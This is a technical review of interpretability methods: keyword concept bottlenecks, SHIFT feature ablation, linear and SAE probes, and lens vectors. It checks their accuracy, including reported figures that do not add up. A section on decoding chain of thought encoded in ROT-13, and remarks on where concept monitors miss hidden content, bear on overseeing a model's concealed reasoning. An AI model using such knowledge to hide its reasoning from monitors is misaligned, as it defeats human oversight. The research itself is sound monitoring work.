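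The split also gives a rough idea of why CBP fell ten points short of the oracle. In a simplified model, a biography's score is jα + gβ plus normal noise with standard deviation 1, where j is the profession, g the gender, and α and β their influence on the score. The accuracy is then Φ(α + β) on the familiar groups and Φ(α − β) on the others, where Φ(t) is the probability that the noise is below t. For the direct probe, the accuracies imply α ≈ 0.88 and β ≈ 1.57, so gender had about 1.8 times the influence of profession. For CBP, they imply α ≈ 1.06 and β ≈ 0.44, so gender had about 0.4 times the influence of profession.

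Setting β to zero for CBP, with everything else unchanged, would give an accuracy of Φ(1.06), or about 86%. On this estimate, the remaining influence of gender lowered CBP's accuracy by only two or three points. The other seven points of lost accuracy had other causes, such as information about profession missing from the twenty scores, or poorly fitted weights. The model is crude because it treats the two unfamiliar groups as equally hard, though their accuracies differ by eleven points.

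The same algebra reveals a problem in the feature skyline's row of the published results, where it gives an average accuracy of 84.2% on female professors and male nurses. If one of those groups were at 62.9%, the reported worst-group accuracy, the other would have to be at 105.5%. If the worst group were in the other pair, the contradiction would be larger. At least one of the three figures must be wrong, unless the groups were far from equal in size, so the comparison between SHIFT's worst-group accuracy and the feature skyline's is unreliable. The rows for the direct probe and CBP are consistent.

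### Results on Gemma-2-2B

The conference version of *Sparse Feature Circuits* adds results for Gemma-2-2B. The researchers inspected 46 features and marked 43 as irrelevant, leaving only three.

| Gemma-2-2B, balanced set | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Male professors, female nurses | Female professors, male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct probe | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% | 99.6% | 35.8% |
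| CBP | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 90.1% |
| Random ablation | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% | 99.6% | 35.0% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% | 97.4% | 92.6% |
| Neuron skyline | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% | 99.4% | 30.8% |
| Feature skyline | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% | 84.5% | 77.1% |
| Oracle | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% | 95.6% | 94.4% |

The last two columns again come from the algebra. (For retrained SHIFT, the worst group is 0.3 points above the average of its pair, a discrepancy small enough to come from slightly unequal groups.)

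CBP worked much better here. Its accuracy was practically the same whether or not gender matched the stereotype, and was within five points of the oracle's. One possible reason is that a larger model represents single words such as "triage" more accurately. Another is that Gemma-2-2B's activations have more dimensions, about 2,300 compared with Pythia's 512. A direction unrelated to the keywords therefore keeps only about 9% of its length when projected onto the keywords' 19-dimensional span, compared with 19% in Pythia. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because the two models differ in many other ways. Marks and colleagues describe the keyword procedure only for Pythia-70M, so the details for Gemma are uncertain.

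SHIFT without retraining did worse than CBP on Gemma. Its accuracy on the worst group was 50.0%, so its accuracy on the other group in that pair must have been about 99%. One would expect this from a classifier that no longer uses gender but predicts one of the two professions too often. Removing 43 features changes the scores, so the old threshold is no longer right. Retraining can correct the threshold, and it raised accuracy from 76.0% to 95.0%.

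Since CBP always fits a new classifier to its restricted input, the fairer comparison is with retrained SHIFT. The gap was about 10 points on Pythia and 5 on Gemma. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, use a score that puts such results on a common scale:

S = (accuracy of the method − accuracy of the biased probe) / (accuracy of the oracle − accuracy of the biased probe)

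By this measure, CBP recovered 69% of the possible improvement on Pythia and 82% on Gemma. SHIFT recovered 86% on Pythia and 30% on Gemma before retraining, and nearly all of it afterwards.

The choice of layer makes the direct probe look worse on Gemma than it otherwise might. For Pythia, Marks and colleagues chose the layer with the best accuracy on held-out ambiguous data. Many of Gemma's layers did equally well by that test, so the researchers chose layer 22 of 26, where the direct probe generalised worst on the balanced set. They say that they wanted as much room for improvement as possible, and that they used the balanced set for no other choice. The direct probe's 67.7% is therefore a worst case, and a probe at another layer might have come closer to the bottleneck.

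### Missing controls for the keyword bottleneck

Marks and colleagues included CBP to compare it with SHIFT, and reported only one version of it. Testing several simple variations would help explain its results.

They did not train the bottleneck on the balanced set. Doing so would show how much information about profession the twenty scores contain when the labels are unambiguous. If such a classifier reached only 86% on Pythia, the rough estimate above would be about right, and most of the shortfall would come from the bottleneck being too narrow. If it reached 93%, the scores would contain all the information the task needs, and the ambiguous labels would explain the shortfall.

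They also did not try random keywords. They did run such a control for SHIFT, where ablating 55 random features changed profession accuracy on Pythia by only a tenth of a point, so SHIFT's success clearly depends on which features a person picks. It is unclear whether the choice of keywords matters as well. Twenty unrelated words, such as "lamp" and "river", would also confine the classifier to a small part of the activation space, and that alone might weaken the gender signal. When Yan and colleagues gave their X-ray bottleneck irrelevant descriptors, it lost some accuracy but still classified fairly well. If a random list scored close to 83%, it would mean that the keywords' meaning mattered little.

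A related test would add "she" and "he" to the list. If accuracy on female professors and male nurses then dropped sharply, that would be good evidence that leaving gender out of the vocabulary protects the classifier.

Using more keywords might help or hurt. With only "nurse" and "professor", mean-centring leaves two vectors that are exact opposites. Training could then set only which end of one line means "nurse" and where the threshold goes, so it couldn't shift weight towards gender. But the classifier would depend entirely on those two words, including any gender association in the difference between them. A list of several hundred words would keep more information about profession, but also more about everything else.

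The comparison with the direct probe also needs some care, because CBP receives more information. Both methods get the same labels, but CBP also gets a list that includes both class names and was written by someone who knew which two professions to separate. The researchers also knew that gender was the signal to avoid, which may have influenced their choices, even if only by making them leave out an obviously gendered word. This is not improper, but the 21-point improvement on Pythia reflects the combined effect of the list and the bottleneck, on a task whose relevant concepts are easy to name.

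### Dependence on the SAE

*Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) reports a later experiment with Pythia-70M on the same biographies. It lists CBP at 83.3% for profession, 60.1% for gender and 67.7% for the worst group, the same figures as in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. It describes the keyword method again but does not report rerunning it.

It is fairly clear from other rows that Muhamed and colleagues reused earlier figures. They describe a neuron skyline that tries ablating from 1 to 200 neurons, yet its three scores are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained with 55. They also describe selecting SAE features automatically using the balanced set, but the scores for their standard SAE are the same as those from the original human judgements. The results for CBP therefore still rest on one group's experiment.

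Muhamed and colleagues tested how SHIFT's results depend on its dictionary. They suspected that a general-purpose SAE lacks features for concepts that are rare in ordinary text. To specialise the SAEs, they used five biographies to retrieve eight million similar tokens from the Pile (a large text collection), then continued training the SAEs on those tokens. After ablation without retraining the probe, profession accuracy was 90.2% with the specialised SAEs and 88.5% with the general ones. With retraining, the difference was only 0.3 points.

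They report a larger gain in worst-group accuracy, from 76.0% to 88.5%. The 88.5% is hard to reconcile with the other figures in its row. If the groups are equal in size, a profession accuracy of 90.2% and a gender accuracy of 53.4% imply an average accuracy of 86.8% on female professors and male nurses, so worst-group accuracy cannot be higher than 86.8%.

They also cut the general SAEs to an eighth of their width, to imitate a dictionary with many features missing. Ablation then gave 80.5% accuracy overall and 48.6% for the worst group, and retraining did not restore accuracy.

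| Pythia-70M, balanced set | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBP, from Marks and colleagues | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Reduced SAEs | 80.5% | 68.2% | 48.6% |
| Reduced SAEs, probe retrained | 80.0% | 68.8% | 57.1% |
| Reduced SAEs, specialised on similar text | 89.6% | 52.2% | 78.8% |

With a poor dictionary, then, removing features works less well than using twenty keywords, even though the balanced set guided the choice of features here. This makes sense if the gender signal survives in the part of the activation that the SAE does not reproduce, since one cannot ablate a feature that the dictionary lacks. A keyword bottleneck instead removes any information the list leaves out, except where that information overlaps with the keyword vectors, so it typically fails by losing useful information along with the unwanted kind.

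### Is the task too easy?

In 2025, critics argued that the biographies are too simple a test to show that SHIFT is useful. Most of the gender signal comes from a few kinds of words, such as pronouns and titles, which one can find without any interpretability method.

They began by repeating SHIFT with only some of the 55 features. Ten of these belong to the SAE on the embeddings, where each vector depends on a single token and not its context. Ablating just those ten gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% for the worst group, while ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. So ablating the features that respond to individual tokens helped more than ablating all those that could take context into account.

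Next, without using SAEs, they deleted pronouns, possessives and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and trained an ordinary linear probe on the ambiguous set. At layer 1 (the second of Pythia's six layers, which are numbered from zero), the probe reached 93.7% accuracy on profession and 89.2% for the worst group. This is as good as retrained SHIFT, and deleting the words takes only a word list and a search command.

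The closest comparison with CBP is at the next-to-last layer, where Marks and colleagues had trained their classifiers. The deletion method reached 86.5% there, and CBP scored 83.3%. Given the seven-point difference between the two layers, CBP might also do better earlier in the network, though the model would then have had fewer layers to combine the tokens of a word like "sabbatical".

Using a different model, the critics trained a probe on only the averaged token embeddings. With the gendered words deleted, it scored 92.7% on balanced data. A classifier given only the words that occur, not their order, can evidently tell most nurses from most professors. The biographies are a weak test of whether a keyword vector captures a concept, because a keyword vector for "hospital" could do well even if it responded only to that word and its near neighbours.

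The critics conclude only that this dataset, or any equally simple one, cannot show whether SHIFT is a good method. They do not claim that SHIFT is a bad one. Such datasets cannot show whether CBP is a good method either.

One of the researchers behind the original experiment argues, in partial defence, that what matters is SHIFT's ability to remove a known unintended signal without any labelled data that separates it from the intended one. As far as this researcher knows, concept bottleneck networks are the only other technique that can work under those conditions. The success of deleting words made the researcher less confident that SHIFT would work on harder tasks, but did not change the researcher's belief that interpretability is well suited to problems of this kind.

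The claim about concept bottlenecks is too strong if taken literally, since deleting words doesn't need separating labels either. The three approaches differ in what the user has to know. Deleting words requires knowing the unintended signal and which words convey it, while writing keywords requires knowing the intended signal and having words for it. SHIFT requires neither in advance, but it does need a dictionary whose features a person can recognise. Deletion isn't possible when no particular words carry the unwanted signal, so the defence is stronger for such cases than for gender in biographies.

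Another participant in that discussion doubted that such cases would often arise in practice, because someone willing to put serious effort into interpretability could instead collect examples in which the two signals disagree. This is plainly true for nurses and professors, but less obviously true for the case that motivates much of the interest, in which "the answer is correct" and "the human evaluator believes it is correct" agree on every example that people can check. Keywords would also be hard to choose in that case, because it is not clear which twenty words would point to the first and away from the second.

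### Harder versions of the test

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAE quality and applied it to Amazon product reviews as well as biographies. In the reviews, the two signals are the kind of product and the customer's rating, and neither depends on a handful of pronouns. They rank each SAE feature by

(v · w) × (average activation in one class − average activation in the other)

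where v is the feature's direction and w is the probe's weight vector. The first factor measures how much the feature moves the probe's score, and the second discards features that are equally active in both classes. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, replaces the human judge. It reads five texts on which the feature is strongly active and the five tokens it promotes most, then rates its relevance to each concept from 0 to 4.

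The judge agreed moderately with human ratings, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). It tended to miss related features, so the researchers counted any rating above zero as related. Their scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.81. They found that ablation improved biased classifiers on both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and that with newer kinds of SAE, a single dictionary at one layer was enough for good performance.

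*SAEBench* (2025), a larger collection of SAE evaluations, adopted the test as "spurious correlation removal", with the same two sources of text. Critics of the original experiment describe these studies, and work by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, as promising results on more complex data, but still consider the settings fairly artificial. Reviews would also be a natural next test for CBP. It is easy to list keywords for product types, and about as easy for praise and complaint, so one could train the same bottleneck with either as the intended signal.

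*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a less encouraging result for SAEs from a different kind of test. It compared probes trained on SAE features with logistic regression on the activations themselves, using test texts that had been changed, for example by translating them into another language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Across eight such datasets, the probes on SAE features often generalised worse than the probes on activations.

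This does not contradict the results for SHIFT, because that comparison did not involve removing irrelevant features to break a tie between two signals. It does suggest that rewriting an activation in terms of interpretable features provides no protection by itself. The random ablations also suggest this, since they used the same dictionaries as SHIFT and did not change the classifier's reliance on gender.

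## Reading a single concept vector without a trained classifier

A keyword concept vector can also serve as a detector by itself. The user takes its cosine similarity to the activation hₜ at each token t of a text:

sₜ = cos(hₜ, c)

The similarities form a curve along the text that should rise where the text concerns the concept. This method needs no labels or training. But a classifier gets its weights and threshold from training, so here the user has to choose the similarity threshold.

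### Finding a name in encoded text

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tried this on text that a model writes in a cipher. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, to write its chain of thought (the reasoning before its answer) in ROT-13. This cipher replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". The answers stayed in English.

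They then asked the model fifty questions that each require two intermediate steps, such as finding the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. The model has to identify Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento. It answered 72% of the questions correctly. Allowing for small spelling errors, the right person appeared in its reasoning about 74% of the time and the right state about 84%.

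To build a concept vector for "Sally Ride", Fang and Marks gave the model an empty pair of thinking tags followed by the name in plain English. They took the activation at the last token in each layer and subtracted activations for random baseline words, which made the readings more accurate. They then computed the cosine similarity between this vector and the activation at every token of the encoded reasoning.

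In individual examples, the similarity peaked where the encoded text discussed the concept, particularly in the middle layers. To measure this across examples, Fang and Marks plotted the similarity at each token against its distance from the nearest encoded mention of the concept. At layer 26, the curve peaked around the mention, compared with a control labeled "Random-Aligned", which presumably aligns the readings on random positions. They then measured the gap between the two curves at the mention for each layer. The gap was widest near layer 20 of the model's 80 and shrank slowly after that.

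Shared spelling cannot explain the match, because the vector comes from "Sally Ride" and the reasoning contains "Fnyyl Evqr". This makes it a better test than the biographies, but it is still a favourable case for the method. The model was fine-tuned on the original model's reasoning converted letter by letter, and Fang and Marks caution that this may have left the English representations in the middle layers largely intact. A code that emerged from reinforcement learning might not map onto English as closely.

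The results are also averages, so a curve can peak in the right place and still be misleading about a particular token. Fang and Marks do not report how often that would happen. The user must also know which name to look for. To decode whole transcripts without knowing the name, Fang and Marks used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output matrix to an intermediate activation and lists the highest-scoring tokens. This worked best around layer 58, much later than the concept vectors did.

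### A vector for every word in the vocabulary

The logit lens has a kind of concept vector for every token, the row of the output matrix that produces the token's score. But it assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) correct for this with a method they call the *Jacobian lens* in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

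A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues compute it from the activation at layer ℓ and position t to the final-layer activation at position t and every later position. They average over positions and over a thousand prompts to get one matrix Jℓ per layer. If uₖ is the output matrix's row for token k, the lens vector for that token is

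vₖ = uₖ Jℓ

For example, suppose u for "nurse" is (1, 0) and the later layers on average turn an activation (a, b) into (2b, a). The lens vector is then (0, 2). An activation of (0, 3) scores 6 for "nurse", whereas the logit lens would score it 0, because it takes the dot product with (1, 0).

A keyword concept vector comes from what the network computes when it reads a word, while a lens vector comes from what makes the network more likely to produce the word, now or later. The user can read a single lens vector like a keyword vector, by dot product or cosine similarity at each token. The lens method covers only single-token words, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate entries, although Gurnee and colleagues also describe extensions to phrases.

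Their main result is that these vectors reveal, and partly control, intermediate steps the model never writes down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a high score for "spider" in its middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" component of the activations for an "ant" component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across fifty such questions, these swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

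The readings were noisy in roughly the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they mostly gave the next word. Fang and Marks got their clearest readings a quarter of the way through a different model. Gurnee and colleagues cannot tell whether the early layers lack such content or the lens fails to read it. The encoded names suggest that vectors made by reading a word may work at depths where lens vectors do not. However, nobody has compared the two on the same model.

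Gurnee and colleagues compared how strongly concept vectors and lens vectors influence the model. They built concept vectors with the carrier-sentence recipe and split each one into a combination of up to 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it, and they swapped that item for another in the activations. With all changes scaled to equal size, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the lens parts and in 5% when they swapped the remainders. When they swapped the lens vectors themselves, the new item reached the top five in 88% of trials.

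If the lens part of a keyword vector has 6.5% of the vector's squared length and is perpendicular to the remainder, an activation that points exactly along the lens part has a cosine similarity of √0.065 ≈ 0.25 to the whole vector. An activation that points along the remainder has a similarity of √0.935 ≈ 0.97. The similarity therefore mostly reflects the remainder, which has little effect on what the model reports. It may still be a good sign of the topic, since a vector can detect a topic without affecting what the model reports.

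### Directions that change with the context

Using a fixed vector means assuming that the concept has roughly the same direction wherever it occurs. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give reason to doubt this for directions based on a model's output. For each of fifty concepts, they had GPT-4.1 mini continue 304 opening phrases twice, once expressing the concept and once neutrally. They built the concept's word list from the tokens that occurred only in the continuations expressing it. They measured how strongly a model expresses the concept by the total probability it gives to those tokens.

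For a single activation in one text, the Jacobian of the later layers gives the direction that most increases the probability of the concept's words. Shafran and Geva computed this direction separately for eight neutral texts per concept, on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In early layers, directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular from one text to another. They became more similar in later layers, but their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 in most of the models. A direction computed from another text aligned with the concept's words at most 0.4 times as well as the text's own direction.

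That seems to conflict with the success of lens vectors, which average over many texts. A little algebra shows that both can be true. If unit vectors for one concept have pairwise cosines of ρ, the average of a large number of them has length √ρ, and each has a cosine of √ρ with that average. With ρ = 0.2, this is about 0.45. The average is then a usable common direction, but a poor guide to any one text. (The comparison is loose, since Shafran and Geva's directions also take account of the output probabilities in each text.)

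They did not test their context-specific directions as detectors. For a fixed direction per concept they used the difference of means and trained linear probes, and asked how effective these are for *steering*, which adds a vector to the activations to change the output. To first order, the change in the concept's probability is a product of three factors:

change ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

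Capacity is how much a step along the direction changes the output overall. Responsiveness is largest when the concept's words already have a moderate share of the probability. Alignment is how well the change targets those words. Difference-of-means directions had 90% more capacity than random directions and 26% more than trained probes.

Alignment can vary even within a short text. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a difference-of-means direction for green had an alignment of 0.88 at the word "green" and 0.14 at the last token.

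Shafran and Geva then retrained the probes within a small subspace of high-capacity directions. Steering improved by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, while median accuracy at detecting the concept fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of the information that identifies a concept is therefore available both inside and outside the directions that drive the output. But these probes used labelled examples and a fitted threshold, so their accuracy doesn't indicate how well a raw cosine similarity would detect a concept.

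### Thresholds and baselines

A similarity of zero is not a natural dividing line. As with the keyword activations before centring, the activations in a text share a large common component μ. If the concept vector has some overlap with μ, every token's score shifts by roughly

(μ · c) / (|h| |c|)

The shift differs from one concept to the next, and so does the amount by which scores vary around it. Suppose a user records the scores of two concept vectors on unrelated text and then reads both at one token:

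| | Average on unrelated text | Standard deviation | Score at the token | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First concept | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 6 |
| Second concept | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.5 |

The second concept has the higher raw score, but the first concept's score is more unusual relative to its baseline. Correcting for this requires only unlabelled text that resembles the text of interest and rarely contains the concept. For example, a baseline from ordinary English might not suit reasoning in ROT-13.

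Even with a baseline, someone must choose a cut-off score. If the cut-off is the 99th percentile of scores on unrelated text, a thousand-token transcript in which the concept never occurs will have about ten false alarms, and searching it for twenty such concepts will produce about two hundred. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so the false alarms may cluster together and look like real detections.

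Gurnee and colleagues often use ranks instead. They count a word as present if, for example, its score is among the 25 highest in the vocabulary at that token. Every score is then compared with the same set of words, but the cutoff of 25 is still a convention, and a word can rank highly just because its lens vector is unusually long. Someone with only a few keyword vectors has no vocabulary to rank against, but could use vectors for a few hundred random words instead.

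Low scores are also hard to interpret. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number word for another in the activations and checked whether the model's answers changed to match. The swap usually failed when the original concept had a low cosine similarity to the activations beforehand. Number words had the lowest similarities. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens vectors for number words may poorly match how it represents them, and the score alone can't show which.

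### A word mentioned and a concept in use

Fang and Marks located their concepts by looking for mentions, so their peak shows that the vector responds to an encoded name, but not whether the model was using the name at that point to work out the answer. The experiments with lens vectors suggest that a high reading is weak evidence of use. Merely mentioning a concept could raise its score almost as much as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model to ignore a concept also left the concept more active than not mentioning it at all.

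A concept can also score high without being mentioned. When the model had read only "shark" in a list of words, the top-scoring concepts included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". After it had read a few words of an eighty-word list of animals, nearly all the words on the list ranked in the top 25 in at least one of the middle layers, including those it had not yet read. A high score for "whale" could therefore just mean that the text is about animals.

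A more direct test used eight passages, each in a language that the text never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or say whether it contained another language. The researchers then swapped the "Spanish" component of the activations for "French", which affected only two of the four tasks. The model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but it still continued the passage in Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence.

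When asked to continue a passage with fixed line widths, the model broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared among the top readings. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how many characters a line contained. The model evidently had some form of the count in both cases, since it needed one to break the lines correctly. A monitor that used only the number vectors would have missed the count in the first case.

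## Accuracy against direct linear probes on other text tasks

Most other comparisons on text use concept vectors built from labelled examples, or train a layer of concept scores inside the model, instead of using keywords. They can still show how much accuracy a classifier loses when it receives only concept scores, and when this restriction helps. But their results do not carry over directly to keyword concept vectors, because a vector read from one word could easily be worse than one fitted to a thousand labelled sentences.

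### Plentiful labels

Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, compared linear probes with concept vectors built from labelled sentences. The sentences came from company reports and news articles. Experts had labelled 2,000 of them for each of the three ESG topics (environmental, social and governance). The researchers used four language models with 8 to 31 billion parameters.

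They obtained the vectors with a *recursive feature machine* (RFM). This algorithm fits a nonlinear classifier to the activations, then computes the gradient g of the classifier's output with respect to each training activation. It averages g gᵀ over all the examples to get a matrix whose leading eigenvectors are the directions that affect the output most. The algorithm then refits the classifier, giving more weight to distances along these directions, and repeats the process. The leading eigenvectors of the last matrix become the concept vectors.

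Hazenoot and colleagues scored each new sentence by taking the cosine similarity between its last-token activation and the first concept vector at each layer, then averaging over the layers. A sentence counted as a match if its score exceeded a threshold chosen on 500 validation sentences. For the linear probe, they trained a classifier for each layer, then a logistic regression that combined the classifiers' outputs. Both methods learned from the same 1,000 sentences. The first three rows below give accuracy on 500 test sentences, averaged over the four models.

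| | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 94.4% | 90.2% | 86.8% |
| First concept vector | 91.5% | 84.8% | 82.1% |
| The model's own yes-or-no answer | 90.8% | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| Always answering "no" (all 2,000 sentences) | 67.1% | 59.8% | 73.1% |

The probe was more accurate for every model and topic, by 4.3 points on average. Five of the twelve differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

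These figures probably overstate how much accuracy a bottleneck would lose. The concept-vector method gives every layer equal weight and fits only a threshold, while the probe learns how much weight to give each layer. A bottleneck would pass several scores to a trained classifier. Without such a classifier, averaging the scores of the five leading vectors gave lower accuracy than the first vector alone in nine of the twelve cases.

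The wording around each sentence also affected the results. Hazenoot and colleagues placed each sentence in a prompt that usually defined the topic, and the two methods often had different prompts. They also tried seven prompts on three models for governance, giving both methods the same prompt each time, and the probe beat the first concept vector in 20 of 21 comparisons. With no prompt, which is how Marks and colleagues processed their biographies, the probe's accuracy was about 83%. The concept vector's was between 75.8% and 78.0%, only a few points better than always answering "no".

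Part of this sensitivity may come from using the last token, whose activation depends heavily on how the prompt ends. A probe on mean-pooled activations varied by at most 2.4 points across the seven prompts, compared with 7.6 to 9.0 points for the first concept vector. The researchers did not try mean-pooling with the concept vectors.

The mean-pooled probe also did better than the average of five concept vectors in a test of whether scores rise with the amount of a concept. The test used ten-sentence paragraphs with zero to ten sentences on the topic. The rank correlation between score and number of on-topic sentences was 0.82 to 0.93 for the mean-pooled probe and 0.41 to 0.83 for the averaged concept vectors.

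In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) used RFM vectors much more like a bottleneck. They projected the activation at each layer onto vectors learned from labelled prompts, then trained a second predictor on the projections from all the layers. When the second predictor is a linear regression, the system is a linear probe on all the layers at once, restricted to the span of the vectors.

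RFM vectors did at least as well as linear regression in this design. Beaglehole and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with several sets of texts containing hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). On HaluEval, RFM vectors followed by linear regression reached 93.7% accuracy, while using linear regression at both stages reached 92.9% and logistic regression at both stages 93.5%. On FAVA, a smaller set, the RFM version scored 68.4% and the linear regression version 66.1%, each with a margin of error of about four points. On a third set, the two scored the same.

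The same kind of vector was therefore less accurate than a probe in one study and matched one in the other. A plausible reason is that Beaglehole and colleagues trained the final step, though the tasks and the amounts of data also differed. If the training explains the difference, that favours concept bottleneck probing over comparing the score from a single vector with a threshold.

### Bottlenecks trained inside language models

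Some researchers build the bottleneck into the language model and train it. Tan and colleagues did this with BERT and GPT-2 in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023), combining concepts that people had labelled with others that ChatGPT proposed and labelled. Another early design, the Text Bottleneck Model, used GPT-4 to score every text on every concept and trained a linear classifier on the scores.

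Labelling with a language model becomes expensive on large datasets. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, point out that labelling 560,000 encyclopedia entries for 476 concepts would take about 267 million queries. They asked ChatGPT to list concepts for each class, but scored the texts against those concepts with a sentence embedding model, which represents a whole sentence as one vector. Each score is the dot product of the text's vector and the concept's vector.

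So far this resembles a keyword bottleneck, with phrases in place of words and an encoder trained to measure similarity. Sun and colleagues then trained a new layer, together with the language model beneath it, to reproduce the scores. A sparse linear classifier on that layer made the final prediction. They compared the result with the same language model, RoBERTa, fine-tuned without a bottleneck. This is a stricter comparison than one with a linear probe, because fine-tuning can change the activations.

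| Test accuracy | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa without a bottleneck | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| Layer trained on similarity scores | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| Layer trained on corrected scores | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Concepts labelled by Llama-3-8B | 92.7% | 95.3% | 89.7% | 98.4% |

SST2 and Yelp contain reviews labeled positive or negative, AG News contains articles on four news topics, and DBpedia contains encyclopedia entries in fourteen categories. With plain similarity scores, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 4.5 to 5 points on SST2, Yelp and AG News, and by about one point on DBpedia.

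The correction in the third row removes nearly all of this loss in accuracy, but it uses the class labels. ChatGPT wrote each concept for a particular class. The correction sets negative scores to zero, and it also sets a text's score to zero for any concept written for a different class. A negative restaurant review therefore gets a zero for every concept on the positive list, whatever it says about the food. Because the layer learns to predict scores that already depend on the class label, its high accuracy does not show that the concepts are sufficient for the task.

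On ambiguous data, this correction would defeat the purpose of the bottleneck. If every nurse in the training set is a woman, every man's corrected score for "triage" is zero, and the layer could learn to produce its "triage" score from gender.

The last row stands in for the two earlier methods and uses Llama-3-8B to label concepts for only 1,000 texts per dataset. Sun and colleagues write that their uncorrected bottleneck significantly outperforms this substitute, but in their results the bottleneck scores lower on three of the four datasets and leads by only 0.4 points on AG News. For these tasks, having a language model label 1,000 texts produced concept scores at least as useful as embedding similarities for the full dataset.

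Sun and colleagues also built a version that generates text and uses the class labels as its concepts. Its classification accuracy was within about half a point of a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B's. Because the concept for the class "sport", for example, is "sport", this is ordinary classification and does not test whether a set of narrower concepts can replace the full activation.

### Probes restricted to SAE features

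A probe can also use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder as inputs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets with Gemma-2-9B. The researchers chose the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. These features form a short list of inputs that someone can try to name, as keyword scores do, but choosing them requires the labelled training data.

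The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes would help someone who already had ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on the activation. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on test data. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test result fell slightly. Probes with more features did better, which fits the pattern for larger concept lists in image models.

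### Few labels

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and found no meaningful average gain from SAE features at any size. This includes the smallest training sets, where a short list of concept scores should in principle help because the classifier has fewer weights to fit.

However, an SAE probe has to select its features using the same few labels, while a keyword list adds knowledge from outside the data. Such knowledge probably gave the image bottleneck of Yang and colleagues its lead with one or two examples per class. It might also help a keyword bottleneck, but that needs testing on text.

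With a modest number of examples, even a very simple concept vector can match a trained probe. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 labelled training texts, half of which contained the concept and were written by GPT-4o mini. Some test texts were deliberately difficult, using a related word in a different sense.

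The *AXBENCH* detectors score each token by taking the dot product of its activation and a concept vector, then combine the token scores into one score for the text. The paper describes the combined score as a maximum in one place and an average in another. It evaluates the detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it.

| Method | Average AUC |
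|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Language model asked to rate the concept's presence | 0.929 |
| Best SAE feature, chosen with the labels | 0.917 |
| Classifier on word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 |

The difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant. Concepts are usually rare in real text, so Wu and colleagues repeated the test with only about 1% of texts containing the concept. In that test, the F1 score averaged over the four layers was 0.75 for the difference of means and 0.69 for the probe. They chose each threshold to maximise F1, so both figures are probably somewhat too high.

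This again suggests that little is lost by averaging activations instead of training a classifier, but it doesn't show what happens when a single keyword replaces the 72 texts that contain each concept. The classifier on word counts scored less than 0.03 lower, so the vocabulary alone is enough to identify the concept in much of this synthetic text. That would make the task easier for a keyword vector, which should respond at least to its own keyword.

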